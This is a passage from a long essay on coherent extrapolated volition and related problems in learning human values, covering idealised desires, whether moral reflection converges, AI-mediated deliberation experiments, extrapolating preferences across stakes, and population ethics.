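Crazy88 and the co-author reply by proposing a parliament, an idea adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The system simulates many versions of the person, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and a selection of them vote and trade with one another. No one has to live every life, and the votes settle disagreements. The two point out three problems with the proposal. No member can compare her own life with all the others. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, a parliament chosen at random would be mostly insane. The simulated people might also be owed moral consideration. The parliament doesn't clearly answer the worry about being better off dead, though a commenter on Arbital's article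 suggests giving the improved self only knowledge and skills that the original could acquire. The improved self would then see the original as misinformed, and could tell her how to improve matters.

Crazy88 and the co-author also argue that CEV can tolerate some errors, because it is a way for an AI to find out roughly what people value. Railton and other philosophers were instead defining a person's good, and a definition that fails in some cases is wrong. This defence covers only one use of extrapolated volition. A reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, treats extrapolated volition as an account of what the word "right" means, and the objections apply in full to that use.

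Norlin thought Rosati had shown that the adviser was hard to imagine, but not that she was impossible. He added that the arguments don't apply to a theory that requires only the knowledge the person herself is capable of having. By that lower standard, the town's system can extrapolate a resident's view of the pond without comparing all her possible lives. It would have trouble deciding whether her daughter should become a nun or a soldier, because as a nun the daughter would judge the two lives differently than she would as a soldier.

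### What justifies idealising

If a person's desires are what make things good for her, it isn't obvious why anyone should look past the desires she has. David Enoch raised this problem in a 2005 paper, *Why Idealize?*, and Sobel sets out his argument. It makes sense to check a watch's battery before trusting the watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, it makes sense to improve someone's knowledge before consulting her desires if those desires are evidence of an independent fact about what is good for her, but subjectivists say there is no such fact. Enoch concluded that if subjectivists rely on actual desires, they get absurd results, such as that box A is good for Fred, and if they rely on informed desires, they are quietly adjusting the theory to produce answers they already believed.

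Sobel doubts that anyone was adjusting the theory to fit. A philosopher who wanted to guarantee particular answers would hardly choose a test whose results are almost impossible to know. His main reply is that a desire based on a false picture of an option isn't really a desire for that option. He compares full information to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has her clear her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry each time, and varies the order, so that she responds to how each flavour actually tastes. The tester needn't know her favourite in advance, or believe that one flavour is best apart from her liking it. In larger choices, full information likewise lets people respond to what the options are actually like, and the facts it supplies are ordinary facts about those options.

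This answer works well for Fred's boxes and the pond, but it is much weaker for Steve. Fred may have an accurate picture of what killing Steve would be like and still want to do it. In Yudkowsky's story, Fred changes his mind because the system reduces his hatred, not because it gives him a better forecast. Sobel himself says that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't guarantee an accurate forecast. So the reply to Enoch supports CEV's "knew more" condition but not its condition about becoming better people. That second condition has to rest on Fred's present hope to stop hating, which a subjectivist can accept because it is an actual desire. This basis does not justify the system in improving someone who has no such hope.

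People who treat coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) purely as a method of finding things out can answer Enoch more simply. They can say that they idealize a person's wants for the same reason one checks a watch's battery, which is to make sure the reading is reliable. But they must then explain what the idealized wants are evidence of.

### Doubts about a hidden common goal

A theory of one person's good might survive all this and still be a bad guide for a society. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the assumption that people share a deep objective which their disagreements obscure. The team, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe CEV as perhaps the most perfect form of that assumption, because they think it implies that moral disagreements come from misunderstanding, too little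 time to think, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. They think some disagreements are fundamental. Societies hold together anyway because laws, courts, legislatures and shared norms of appropriate behaviour keep conflicts within bounds. They would rather have AI developers ask how people who disagree can live together, and make sure that people on the losing side of a decision stay engaged.

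This reading is partly unfair. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a grand unifying moral theory for everyone to find, and his proposal leaves open whether people who reflect would come to agree. According to Arbital, the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. If people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second.

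The objection still has force. Leibo and colleagues argue that any morality able to please everyone must be thin, and a rule that forbids catastrophe but doesn't cover pizza is thin. The town's residents would still need a council to settle most questions about fences and floodlights. Leibo and colleagues add that even preventing human extinction is controversial once somebody has to pay for it, because other people would rather spend the money on the sick.

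Their alternative has a weakness that extrapolation was meant to address. They acknowledge that people in slave-owning societies considered slavery appropriate. Institutions can keep the peace among those who have a voice at the expense of those who have none. Norms do change, but someone first has to see what is wrong with them, and Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that could detect such errors early. He suggested that later generations might be as horrified by chimpanzees in cages, or by compulsory schooling, as people today are by slavery.

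### From the 2004 essay to a later plan

Yudkowsky wrote in May 2004 that his essay should stay current until late June, but then added that after two days he had realized he was mixing up two purposes. One was to describe rules that people might live under permanently. The other was to design a starting procedure that would work out what people wanted and then be replaced by it, whether that was a different AI, a constitution or something else. He chose the starting procedure and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

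Yudkowsky kept the idea of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), but Arbital's later article restricts when anyone should use it. The article describes CEV as a target for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are already extremely confident that they can align it to complicated goals. It recommends that a project's first advanced AI be a "Task AGI", which has broad, human-like abilities but does limited jobs. According to the article, a CEV system would be harder to make safe because its mission is open-ended, and instructions such as "know more" are vague and full of value judgements. The builders might first need an AI that reliably understood what they meant before they could explain CEV to it. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepted a criticism of one method for combining people's wishes and said that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for unenhanced humans to attempt anyway.

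Arbital also describes a problem with checking the result. Suppose the ancient Greeks had built a CEV system and looked at its output before switching it on. They might have been appalled to find a future without glorious deaths in battle, and would not have recognised their own values in it, but most people today would think the output was right. If they had chosen not to look, to avoid the temptation to overrule it, they could not have noticed a catastrophic fault, such as one that would turn their world into paperclips.

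## Whether reflection converges

If the ancient Greeks had kept arguing about their values for another two thousand years, they might have arrived at the values most people hold today, or at different ones that suited them just as well. An AI system that acts on what people would want after reflection has to predict which kind of outcome to expect. If reflection leads the town's residents to the same values, the system can work out one answer and act on it. If it leads them to different values, or if the same resident could reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection goes, the system has several answers and no obvious way to choose between them.

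### Three premises

The argument for convergence runs as follows:

1. Most disagreement about values comes from mistakes of fact or logic.
2. Reflection, with enough time and information, removes those mistakes.
3. The disagreement that remains is small.

If all three premises are true, people who reflect for long enough will end up with much the same values. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill discuss this argument in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future. They think the argument has some force, but not enough to make convergence likely.

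The first premise fits many everyday disputes. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. The town's argument about fencing the pond could be similar, if one side thinks fences prevent drownings and the other thinks children climb over them. Accident records from other towns would help settle it.

But people's values also influence which facts they believe. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, cite a theory that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others, so that someone thinking alone tends to gather evidence for what she already believes. A resident who hates the look of fences may persuade herself that they don't work. Her disagreement with her neighbour then seems to be about facts, but if someone showed her the accident records, she might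 find another reason to oppose the fence.

The same theory casts doubt on the second premise, because it implies that some kinds of reflection entrench mistakes. The effect seems to depend on how people reflect. Li and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment by Philip Fernbach and co-authors, who asked people to explain step by step how a policy would work. Explaining made people less confident that they understood the policy and moderated their views, whereas listing reasons for a position does not have the same effect.

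In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that a very capable AI adviser could correct far more mistakes than people can alone, but they doubt that people would let it advise them without restrictions. Politicians today pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Someone with firm religious or environmental beliefs might likewise ask an AI to reflect only within limits that protect those beliefs. People may also ignore the conclusions of reflection. A man might suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, he would no longer think it right to favour his partner over a stranger, but he would probably still buy her a birthday present.

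### How much disagreement remains

People with very different outlooks nearly all value health, wealth and the freedom to run their own lives, which gives the third premise some support. In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons not to infer much from this agreement.

One is that these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying desires matters will both vote for a hospital. They have little to argue about until most people are healthy and they must decide what health is for.

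People may also agree on moral questions because they have reasons to conform. Someone with unusual moral views can lose friends and business, and pressure on behaviour eventually changes belief. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval is presumably sincere, but it did not begin with reflection, and agreement of this kind might not last without the pressure.

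Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from one spot in different directions. The walkers must still be close together after 10 metres, but that is little evidence of where they will be after 100 miles. If two walkers' headings differ by 5 degrees, the gap between them is about 8.7 per cent of the distance each has walked (2 × sin 2.5°), which is 0.9 metres after 10 metres and 8.7 miles after 100 miles.

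The size of the gap depends on the walkers keeping to their headings. If each chose a new direction at random every 10 metres, they would typically be only about 1.1 miles apart after walking 100 miles. If both were heading for the same hill, they would meet at the top whatever directions they started in. The analogy shows that present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, but it can't show that people's values will diverge. That depends on whether something draws people toward the same values, as the hill draws the walkers to the same place.

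Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if there are no moral facts independent of what people think, probably nothing makes people's values converge when they reflect. Their reason is that facts and logic leave some questions open, which they call "free parameters". Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. They still have to agree on what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it, including experiences nobody has had yet. They also have to agree on how to reflect, such as how far to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory.

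This makes exact agreement unlikely, but that is a very demanding standard. Forethought's essay is about whether humanity will achieve most of the value it could, and Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures would do so. The town's system needs residents to agree, for instance, that children shouldn't paddle in polluted water, rather than on the best possible park.

### The order in which people think

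Even a single resident could reach different conclusions depending on what she read first or whom she talked to. This is called path dependence, meaning that the end point of reflection depends on how someone reflects and in what order.

A hypothetical resident's view of how the park should be used is scored from 0 (all sports pitches) to 10 (all wild meadow). She starts at 5 and will hear two good arguments, one supporting a score of 8 and the other a score of 2. If an argument's conclusion is within 4 points of her current view, she moves halfway towards it. Otherwise, she finds it too far-fetched to consider.

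If she hears the argument for meadows first, she moves from 5 to 6.5. The argument for pitches is now 4.5 points away, so she dismisses it. If she hears the argument for pitches first, she moves to 3.5 and dismisses the argument for meadows. If she then keeps reflecting on the argument she accepted, she approaches 8 in the first case and 2 in the second, and the gap between the two outcomes grows from 3 points to nearly 6.

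One could object that refusing to hear the second argument was a mistake, and that ideal reflection would exclude such mistakes. If she weighed every argument equally whatever its conclusion, the order wouldn't matter. But most people would think it reasonable to give less of a hearing to an argument for something that seems monstrous, such as torturing children. Where to draw this line is one of the questions that facts and logic don't settle.

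### Choosing a way to reflect

A system could try to avoid path dependence by using only the best way of reflecting, but it would have to identify which way is best. Philosophers sympathetic to idealised values have found this surprisingly hard.

If reflection itself makes things valuable for the resident, there is no independent truth by which to judge a method of reflection. The system could use the method she now prefers, but she may never have thought about it, or may prefer one that protects her prejudices. It could use the method she would prefer after reflecting, but this is circular, because the system must already have picked a method to find out what she would prefer. Requiring that she approve of the method after going through it doesn't help either, since even brainwashing can leave people grateful for it.

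Knowledge and consistency may also be too little to determine what a person would value. With complete knowledge, the resident would know how many butterflies a meadow would attract and how many children would lose their football pitch, but not how much to care about the butterflies. Without any factual error or inconsistency, she might become a botanist who would fence off half the park, a coach who would put up floodlights, or a campaigner who would break into building sites to protect newts. Each would be an ideal version of her, and each would think the others had missed something important.

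One option is to favour the ideal self most like the resident today, but resemblance to her is not obviously a merit, since the reason for idealising was that she might be badly mistaken. A parliament of ideal selves, like the one crazy88 and a co-author proposed, might agree on a plan, but for conflicting reasons, and the actual resident would have little idea how the vote had gone or why it should influence her. A third option is to let the resident, as she is now, choose which ideal self to trust. This seems to put an uninformed person back in charge, though every self she could choose would already be well informed and consistent. An AI system could describe the candidates to her, but if it guessed which one she would choose, she would not have made the choice herself.

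The last problem is passivity. Someone who defines her values as whatever her ideal self would decide may come to treat them as facts for her, or a machine, to discover. But her ideal self has all the facts and still has to decide, with nobody wiser to ask. At some point, reflection requires choosing what sort of person to be. If she hasn't made that choice, a system that acts on its prediction of what her ideal self would decide makes it for her.

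### Facts that undermine values

Some facts might undermine people's real values, whereas the convergence argument assumes that facts clear up disagreement and leave those values intact. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that use the evolutionary origin of values to discredit them. It gives the example of a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but she has lost her reason for holding it.

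According to these arguments, natural selection has acted somewhat like the pill, because it favoured attitudes that helped people's ancestors survive and have children, whether or not those attitudes were correct. Some philosophers use these arguments against one kind of value, such as the wish for retribution or the preference for one's own species, and others use them against morality as a whole.

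The arguments can also affect idealised values. In one of Dale and Saad's examples, a person believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up the belief if she knew everything, including how it evolved. If her values are the ones she would keep if she knew everything, a fact about how this belief evolved is evidence that it was never one of them, though she might not accept that account of herself.

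Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial", and some critics reject them because they would discredit too many other beliefs. But the arguments could divide people even if they are unsound. Dale and Saad describe how an AI system that learned to reject favouritism towards one's own species, because it comes from tribal instincts, might go on to reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason. Two careful people who knew the same facts about evolution and began with the same affection for their families could also take this reasoning to different lengths. One might reject only favouritism towards their own species, while the other rejected every preference that comes from tribal instincts.

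### Reasons to expect agreement

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are right, reflective people might converge as mathematicians do, because there is a truth to find. Debunking arguments are partly an attack on this idea, since they cast doubt on whether evolution gave people any ability to detect moral truth.

In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that realism makes convergence more likely, but they suspect that the correct morality would strike most people as very strange and that people might not follow it. If moral beliefs motivate people automatically, those with something to lose may prefer not to learn the truth, as some people avoid being lectured about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't motivate people automatically, everyone could agree about what is right without changing how they act.

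Moorhouse and MacAskill also find both broad convergence and almost no convergence more plausible than the common view that reflective humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. Shared human nature seems too vague to settle every open question, so exact agreement would require the influence of something in the world itself, which ought to affect aliens and AI systems too. This reasoning again concerns exact agreement. Human nature could still be enough to make people agree that they don't want to be in pain.

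There is also historical support for convergence. Over a few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and accepted democracy and the equality of women. The World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across countries, finds a shift from traditional towards secular values as societies industrialise, and from a concern with survival towards self-expression as they move beyond industry. If greater knowledge and education drove these changes, more of both could bring people's values closer still.

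Moorhouse and MacAskill think other explanations are just as good. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialise first and win wars. They may suit an economy that depends on educated workers, in which case they could fade once machines do the work. Or trade may have rewarded countries for resembling one another. People who grew up with modern values also tend to see any history that led to those values as progress. Many past reforms happened because the people who suffered protested, which chickens in factory farms can't do. A record of changing opinions isn't enough to show how much of the change came from reflection.

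Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does not require full convergence, because the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Some agreement seems likely to survive, since hardly anyone would want broken glass in a paddling pond, however they reflected on it.

But the system's own method can create apparent agreement. Suppose the system predicted what every resident would conclude after hearing the argument for meadows first. If they all reasoned like the resident in the example above, it would find the town united near 8 on the scale, or near 2 if they had all heard the argument for pitches first. To tell real agreement from this effect, the system would have to vary the order and manner of reflection, and count only the conclusions that people reached under most of these variations.

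### What happens when people deliberate

Researchers can watch people reflect together for short periods. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of citizens, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. Citizens' assemblies and juries work similarly, often to produce a recommendation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) summarises research in which citizens' assemblies sometimes made opinions more alike and sometimes polarised them.

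Tessler and colleagues tested whether an AI mediator could do better, in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They called the mediator the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in groups of about five privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The members then ranked the drafts, criticised the winner, and ranked revised versions. A round took about 15 minutes.

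The team measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points across three sets of groups. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person switching to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

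*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) treats the narrower divisions as a sign that some people's beliefs changed. This fits participants' reports that they had moved closer to the group in 30 per cent of rounds and had not moved in 60 per cent. Mediation, rather than reflection, seems to have made the difference, because agreement did not change among another 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement. Human mediators produced a similar effect when their statements beat the machine's.

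The Habermas Machine is also designed to find wording that people will endorse, so it favours agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with the autonomy that deliberation is supposed to respect. Some participants may have endorsed a statement because it summarised the discussion fairly, without being persuaded by it.

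Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. On five of the questions, the team found some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups, and no sign that a slant in the AI's statements explained the shift. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change.

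However, groups can move in the same direction without converging. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, which left the assembly more evenly divided. If the groups were all moving towards the same view, some of them had to become more divided on the way.

Li and colleagues separated private reflection from discussion. They put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes watching an unrelated video, writing out their thoughts, or talking to a chatbot that asked questions without taking sides.

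People who wrote alone ended up with slightly more extreme views than those who watched the video. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen writer had roughly a 54 per cent chance of being more extreme than a randomly chosen viewer. The evidence is weak, because the team made 18 comparisons at this stage without adjusting for their number, and about one would pass the usual significance test by chance. Discussion then brought people's views closer together in every condition. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two most opposed members of a group shrank by 0.37 points in groups that had watched the video, 0.45 in those that had written alone and 0.56 in those that had used the chatbot.

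The experiment is also a small test of path dependence. People who had talked to the chatbot did more of their rethinking before the discussion, while those who had watched the video did more during it. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount (0.73 to 0.79 points) and, on average, in the same direction. The route therefore made little difference to where people ended up on average, at least over a period of half an hour.

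Half an hour is far less reflection than CEV requires. If one 15-minute round with the Habermas Machine corresponds to the walkers' first 10 metres, 100 miles would take about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work on a single question. Both teams also measured opinions right after the discussions, so their results don't show whether people still held the new views a month later.

They also asked about policies rather than the values behind them. Someone who turns against facial recognition after hearing how often it misidentifies people may care about safety and privacy exactly as much as before. Her change of mind supports the premise that some disagreement rests on mistakes, but it doesn't show how far apart she and her neighbour would be if both had corrected all their mistakes.

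## Scaling preferences from small stakes to large

Even if residents had corrected all their mistakes, the town's system would still have learned their wishes mainly from their answers about small decisions, such as where to put a bench. Using those answers to decide whether to sell a park requires an assumption about how the strength of each resident's wishes changes with the stakes, and very different assumptions fit the same answers.

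### Two curves that begin together

A utility function, u(x), measures how much someone values an amount x of something. Suppose x is the area of new meadow in hectares. For one resident, u = x, so twice as much meadow is always twice as good. For her neighbour, u = 1 − e^(−x), which rises ever more slowly and never reaches 1. A strip of 0.01 hectares is worth 0.01 to her and 0.00995 to her neighbour, a difference of half a per cent. Ten hectares are worth 10 to her and just under 1 to her neighbour.

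A survey about path-side strips could not distinguish the two, because people's answers vary from one day to the next by far more than half a per cent. A reward model fitted to such answers could end up with either curve. But the residents would disagree if the town had to choose between planting one hectare for certain and bidding for a grant that gave it an even chance of planting ten hectares or none. The first resident would bid, since the grant is worth 5 to her on average and the single hectare only 1. Her neighbour would take the hectare, which is worth 0.63 to him, while the bid is worth 0.50.

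### A small bet that rules out every large one

The meadow survey did not settle the large choices. Rabin (2000) showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that small choices can also imply far too much about large ones. Under expected-utility theory, modest aversion to small risks can imply implausibly strong aversion to large ones.

Rabin proved that, under expected utility theory, a person who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. The theory assumes that she assigns a utility to each total amount of wealth and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The proof also assumes that an extra dollar is never worth more to her than the one before it.

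To see why, call the utility of the last $100 she owns one unit. She refuses the bet, so the next $110 is worth at most one unit to her. Later dollars are worth no more than earlier ones, so the last $100 of that $110 is worth at most 10/11 of a unit. She would refuse the same bet if she were $110 richer, so the $110 after that is worth at most 10/11 of a unit, and each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before. The series 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … adds up to 11, so no prize can be worth more than 11 units. Each successive loss, however, takes away more utility. Losing the first $110 takes away at least 1.1 units and losing the next $110 at least 1.21, so losing $1,000 takes away at least 15 units.

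Nobody can check what she would do at every level of wealth, but a weaker assumption leads to a result almost as strange. If she refused the small bet only until she was $11,000 richer, the same arithmetic implies she would still turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $5 million. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so something must be wrong with the extrapolation.

### Gains and losses from where people stand

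One reply is that people judge a bet by gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than by their total wealth. Rabin suspected that the main cause was loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Suppose the woman counts every lost dollar double. She will refuse to risk $100 for $110 at any level of wealth, because 110 is less than 200, but she will risk $1,000 for any prize above $2,000. Both models fit her refusal of the small bet, but only the one based on total wealth predicts that she would turn down a chance to win millions.

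Economists dispute how much of expected utility theory survives Rabin's argument. According to Schechter (2006), Cox and Sadiraj replied that the problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility, so giving up expected utility does not by itself solve the problem.

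Reference points also complicate large decisions. A resident who has always had the park would count its sale as a loss, while someone who moved to the town after the sale would count buying it back as a gain. If both feel losses twice as strongly as gains, they will put very different values on the same park, and the system has to decide whose reference point to use.

Some of the AI models that might make such decisions also become more cautious as the stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested six models on gambles with average payouts from $10 to $10 million. At the lowest stakes, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 per cent of a gamble's average value for certainty, and at $10 million they gave up about 15 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10 to 24 per cent, and GPT 5.6 Sol from nothing to about 8. Two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral at all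 stakes. The cause is uncertain, though the larger models may be reproducing human patterns in their training data. A fund manager who tested one of the four larger models with a small sum would underestimate how cautiously it would handle the full portfolio.

The rise is still much gentler than a single utility curve over wealth would produce. On such a curve, the share people give up for certainty grows roughly in proportion to the stakes while the stakes are small, so someone who gives up 5 per cent at $10 would become extremely cautious long before the stakes reached $10 million.

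Developers can instead train a model to follow a curve they have chosen. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) measured how often models picked the best option under a curve of the same shape as the neighbour's. After one kind of training on demonstrations, all four models picked it less often at astronomical stakes than at medium ones, by 3.5 to 8 percentage points. The models differed much more from one another, with rates at medium stakes ranging from 20 to 90 per cent.

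### Paying to save birds

*Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 2010, a reprint of a 1992 monograph) describes an experiment on whether people will pay more to protect more of something. The researchers asked people in two shopping malls the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, for nets over waste-oil ponds that kill migrating waterfowl. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group.

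This pattern is called scope insensitivity. A system that read the first group's answers as a price of 4 cents per bird would predict that a household would pay $8,000 a year to save 200,000 birds. If it started from the third group's answers, it would predict that a household would pay less than a dollar to save 2,000 birds.

Some respondents may have pictured a single oil-soaked bird and based the amount they would pay on that image, in which case they made a mistake about scale that better information might correct. Others may have wanted oil companies to clean up after themselves, however many birds landed in the ponds. Their answers would then accurately reflect a value that has little to do with the number of birds, and multiplying by that number would misrepresent it.

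Defenders of such surveys, including the economist Richard Carson, replied that well-designed ones usually do find that people will pay more for more of a good. The bird questionnaire's design supports their reply, because it also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl in the region, which was "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent". People who focused on these percentages had little reason to offer different amounts. The samples were also small, and Desvousges and colleagues calculated that some of the differences between groups would have become statistically significant if the samples had been at least twice as large. Even then, a hundred times as many birds would have raised the average payment by only a tenth.

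Survey answers can also vary with scale without showing how to extrapolate. Suppose a better survey found that people would pay $25 to save 2,000 birds and $50 to save 200,000. The system would still have to guess whether they would pay $100 to save 20 million or still only $50.

Developers who use language models in place of human raters may run into a similar flattening. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. When nine post-trained models rated one sum at a time, their ratings grew as a power of the amount, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. Multiplying the sum by 60 makes the rating about 4.5 times as high at the largest exponent and raises it by about 4 per cent at the smallest.

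### Values with and without a ceiling

The neighbour's liking for meadows has an upper limit, and moral values might have one too. "No Easy Eutopia", an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), compares moral views by how value grows with the amount of good. On unbounded views, more good can add value without limit, while on bounded views the total can never pass some fixed amount.

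One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's test cases is a choice between a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion free and happy people live in our solar system and a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and human extinction otherwise. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, the gamble is vastly better. They accept that preferring the gamble can seem fanatical. A low ceiling on value avoids this conclusion, because the guaranteed future already achieves much of the value possible.

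But a view with a ceiling needs a rule for combining good and bad. Suppose one plan produces 10 units of good and 1 of bad, while another produces 5 units of good and no bad. A joint rule subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the curve. With the neighbour's curve, the first plan scores 0.9999 and the second 0.993, so the first wins narrowly. A separate rule applies the curve to the good, applies its mirror image to the bad, and adds the results. The first plan then scores 0.37 and loses to the second, which still scores 0.993. If every amount is a hundred times smaller, the first plan wins under both rules by similar margins (0.086 under the joint rule and 0.085 under the separate rule, against 0.049 for the second plan). The system could therefore learn almost nothing about which rule someone follows from her choices in small cases.

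Both rules give strange results on the largest scales. If the ceiling were so low that one happy solar system got halfway to it, then under the separate rule a civilisation spread over 10²² stars would lose more than half its value if one part in 10²² of it were bad. With the same ceiling under the joint rule, if good and bad balanced exactly across millions of galaxies, adding one happy solar system would turn the whole from worthless to mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill count these results against low ceilings. If the ceiling applies to the value of the entire universe instead, it may make no practical difference, because humans could affect only a tiny part of the total, and the curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, as it was for the strip of meadow.

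Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that the value anyone could achieve is finite unless current physics is badly wrong. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 100,000 years, it would become 10⁸⁶⁰ times larger, which they think is incompatible with the space and matter within reach. They also note that "more is better" holds only locally, since more blueberries are an improvement until there are absurdly many. But the physical limit doesn't limit how much people want. If the town has room for only ten hectares of meadow, the resident with u = x still wants all ten.

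A system that can't tell which of the two curves someone has could average them, but the result depends on how it scales one curve against the other. Suppose it must choose between one hectare for certain and a 30 per cent chance of ten. If it scales the curves to agree for small amounts, as above, the certain hectare has an average value of 0.82 and the gamble 1.65, so it chooses the gamble. If it instead gives ten hectares a value of 1 on both curves, the averages are 0.37 and 0.30, so it chooses the certain hectare. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the same problem affects attempts to average across moral theories.

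### The repugnant conclusion

The total view in population ethics holds that a population's value is the sum of everyone's well-being. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total well-being of one trillion. Twenty trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a well-being of 0.1 each, have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks the second population higher. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion in the 1980s and spent decades looking for a good way to avoid it.

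The repugnant conclusion is hard to avoid because a series of small, apparently harmless steps leads to it. Suppose everyone in a town has a well-being of 100. First, an equal number of people join at 50, who have good lives and make nobody worse off. Then well-being is redistributed so that everyone is at 76, slightly above the average of 75. Neither step seems to make things worse. But after twenty rounds in the same proportions, there are about a million times as many people, each at 0.4.

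Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Michael Huemer, for example, argues that people's horror at it is unreliable because they can't properly imagine very large numbers. If he is right, they are making much the same mistake as someone who offers $80 whether the nets save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Others trust the horror and conclude that one of the steps must be wrong, even if it looked harmless in a single town.

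Critical-level views avoid the conclusion by subtracting some positive level from each person's well-being before adding up the total. If the level is 1, each life at 0.1 takes 0.9 away from the total, so having the twenty trillion people is worse than having nobody at all. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that such a view could give a negative value to a future full of happy but very short lives.

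People on both sides might agree that the town should build ten more houses if the newcomers would live well there and harm nobody. The system therefore can't infer from residents' answers about ten houses which side they would take. It could ask them directly about twenty trillion people, but Huemer would say those are the answers to distrust.

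## Unfamiliar situations and strong optimisation

Ten new houses and twenty trillion lives differ in scale, but everyone knows what a house or a life is. An AI system acting for the town can also face situations where the concepts behind a value no longer clearly apply. Even where they do apply, a system that searches hard enough for the best score may find plans that score well but that nobody wants.

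### A silent crowd

Suppose every quiet park in the survey pictures was nearly empty and every noisy one was crowded, and residents preferred the quiet, empty ones. Their answers don't show whether they dislike noise or crowds, and so far it hasn't mattered. Then sixty people ask to practise tai chi silently on the lawn every morning. A system that learned to avoid noise will approve the request, and one that learned to avoid crowds will refuse it. If residents only minded the noise, refusing is over-extension, because it applies their answers about noisy crowds to a silent crowd, which the survey didn't show them.

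Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's values, calls this kind of breakdown model splintering. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview, he says it happens when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal stop working. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept beyond that point. The cases range from trivial to bewildering. A car painted a new colour is obviously still a car. Energy meant something slightly different after Einstein, but physicists had little doubt about which new quantity was its successor. Temperature has two successors, since physicists now define it from energy and entropy, while other people still use the word for how hot the day feels.

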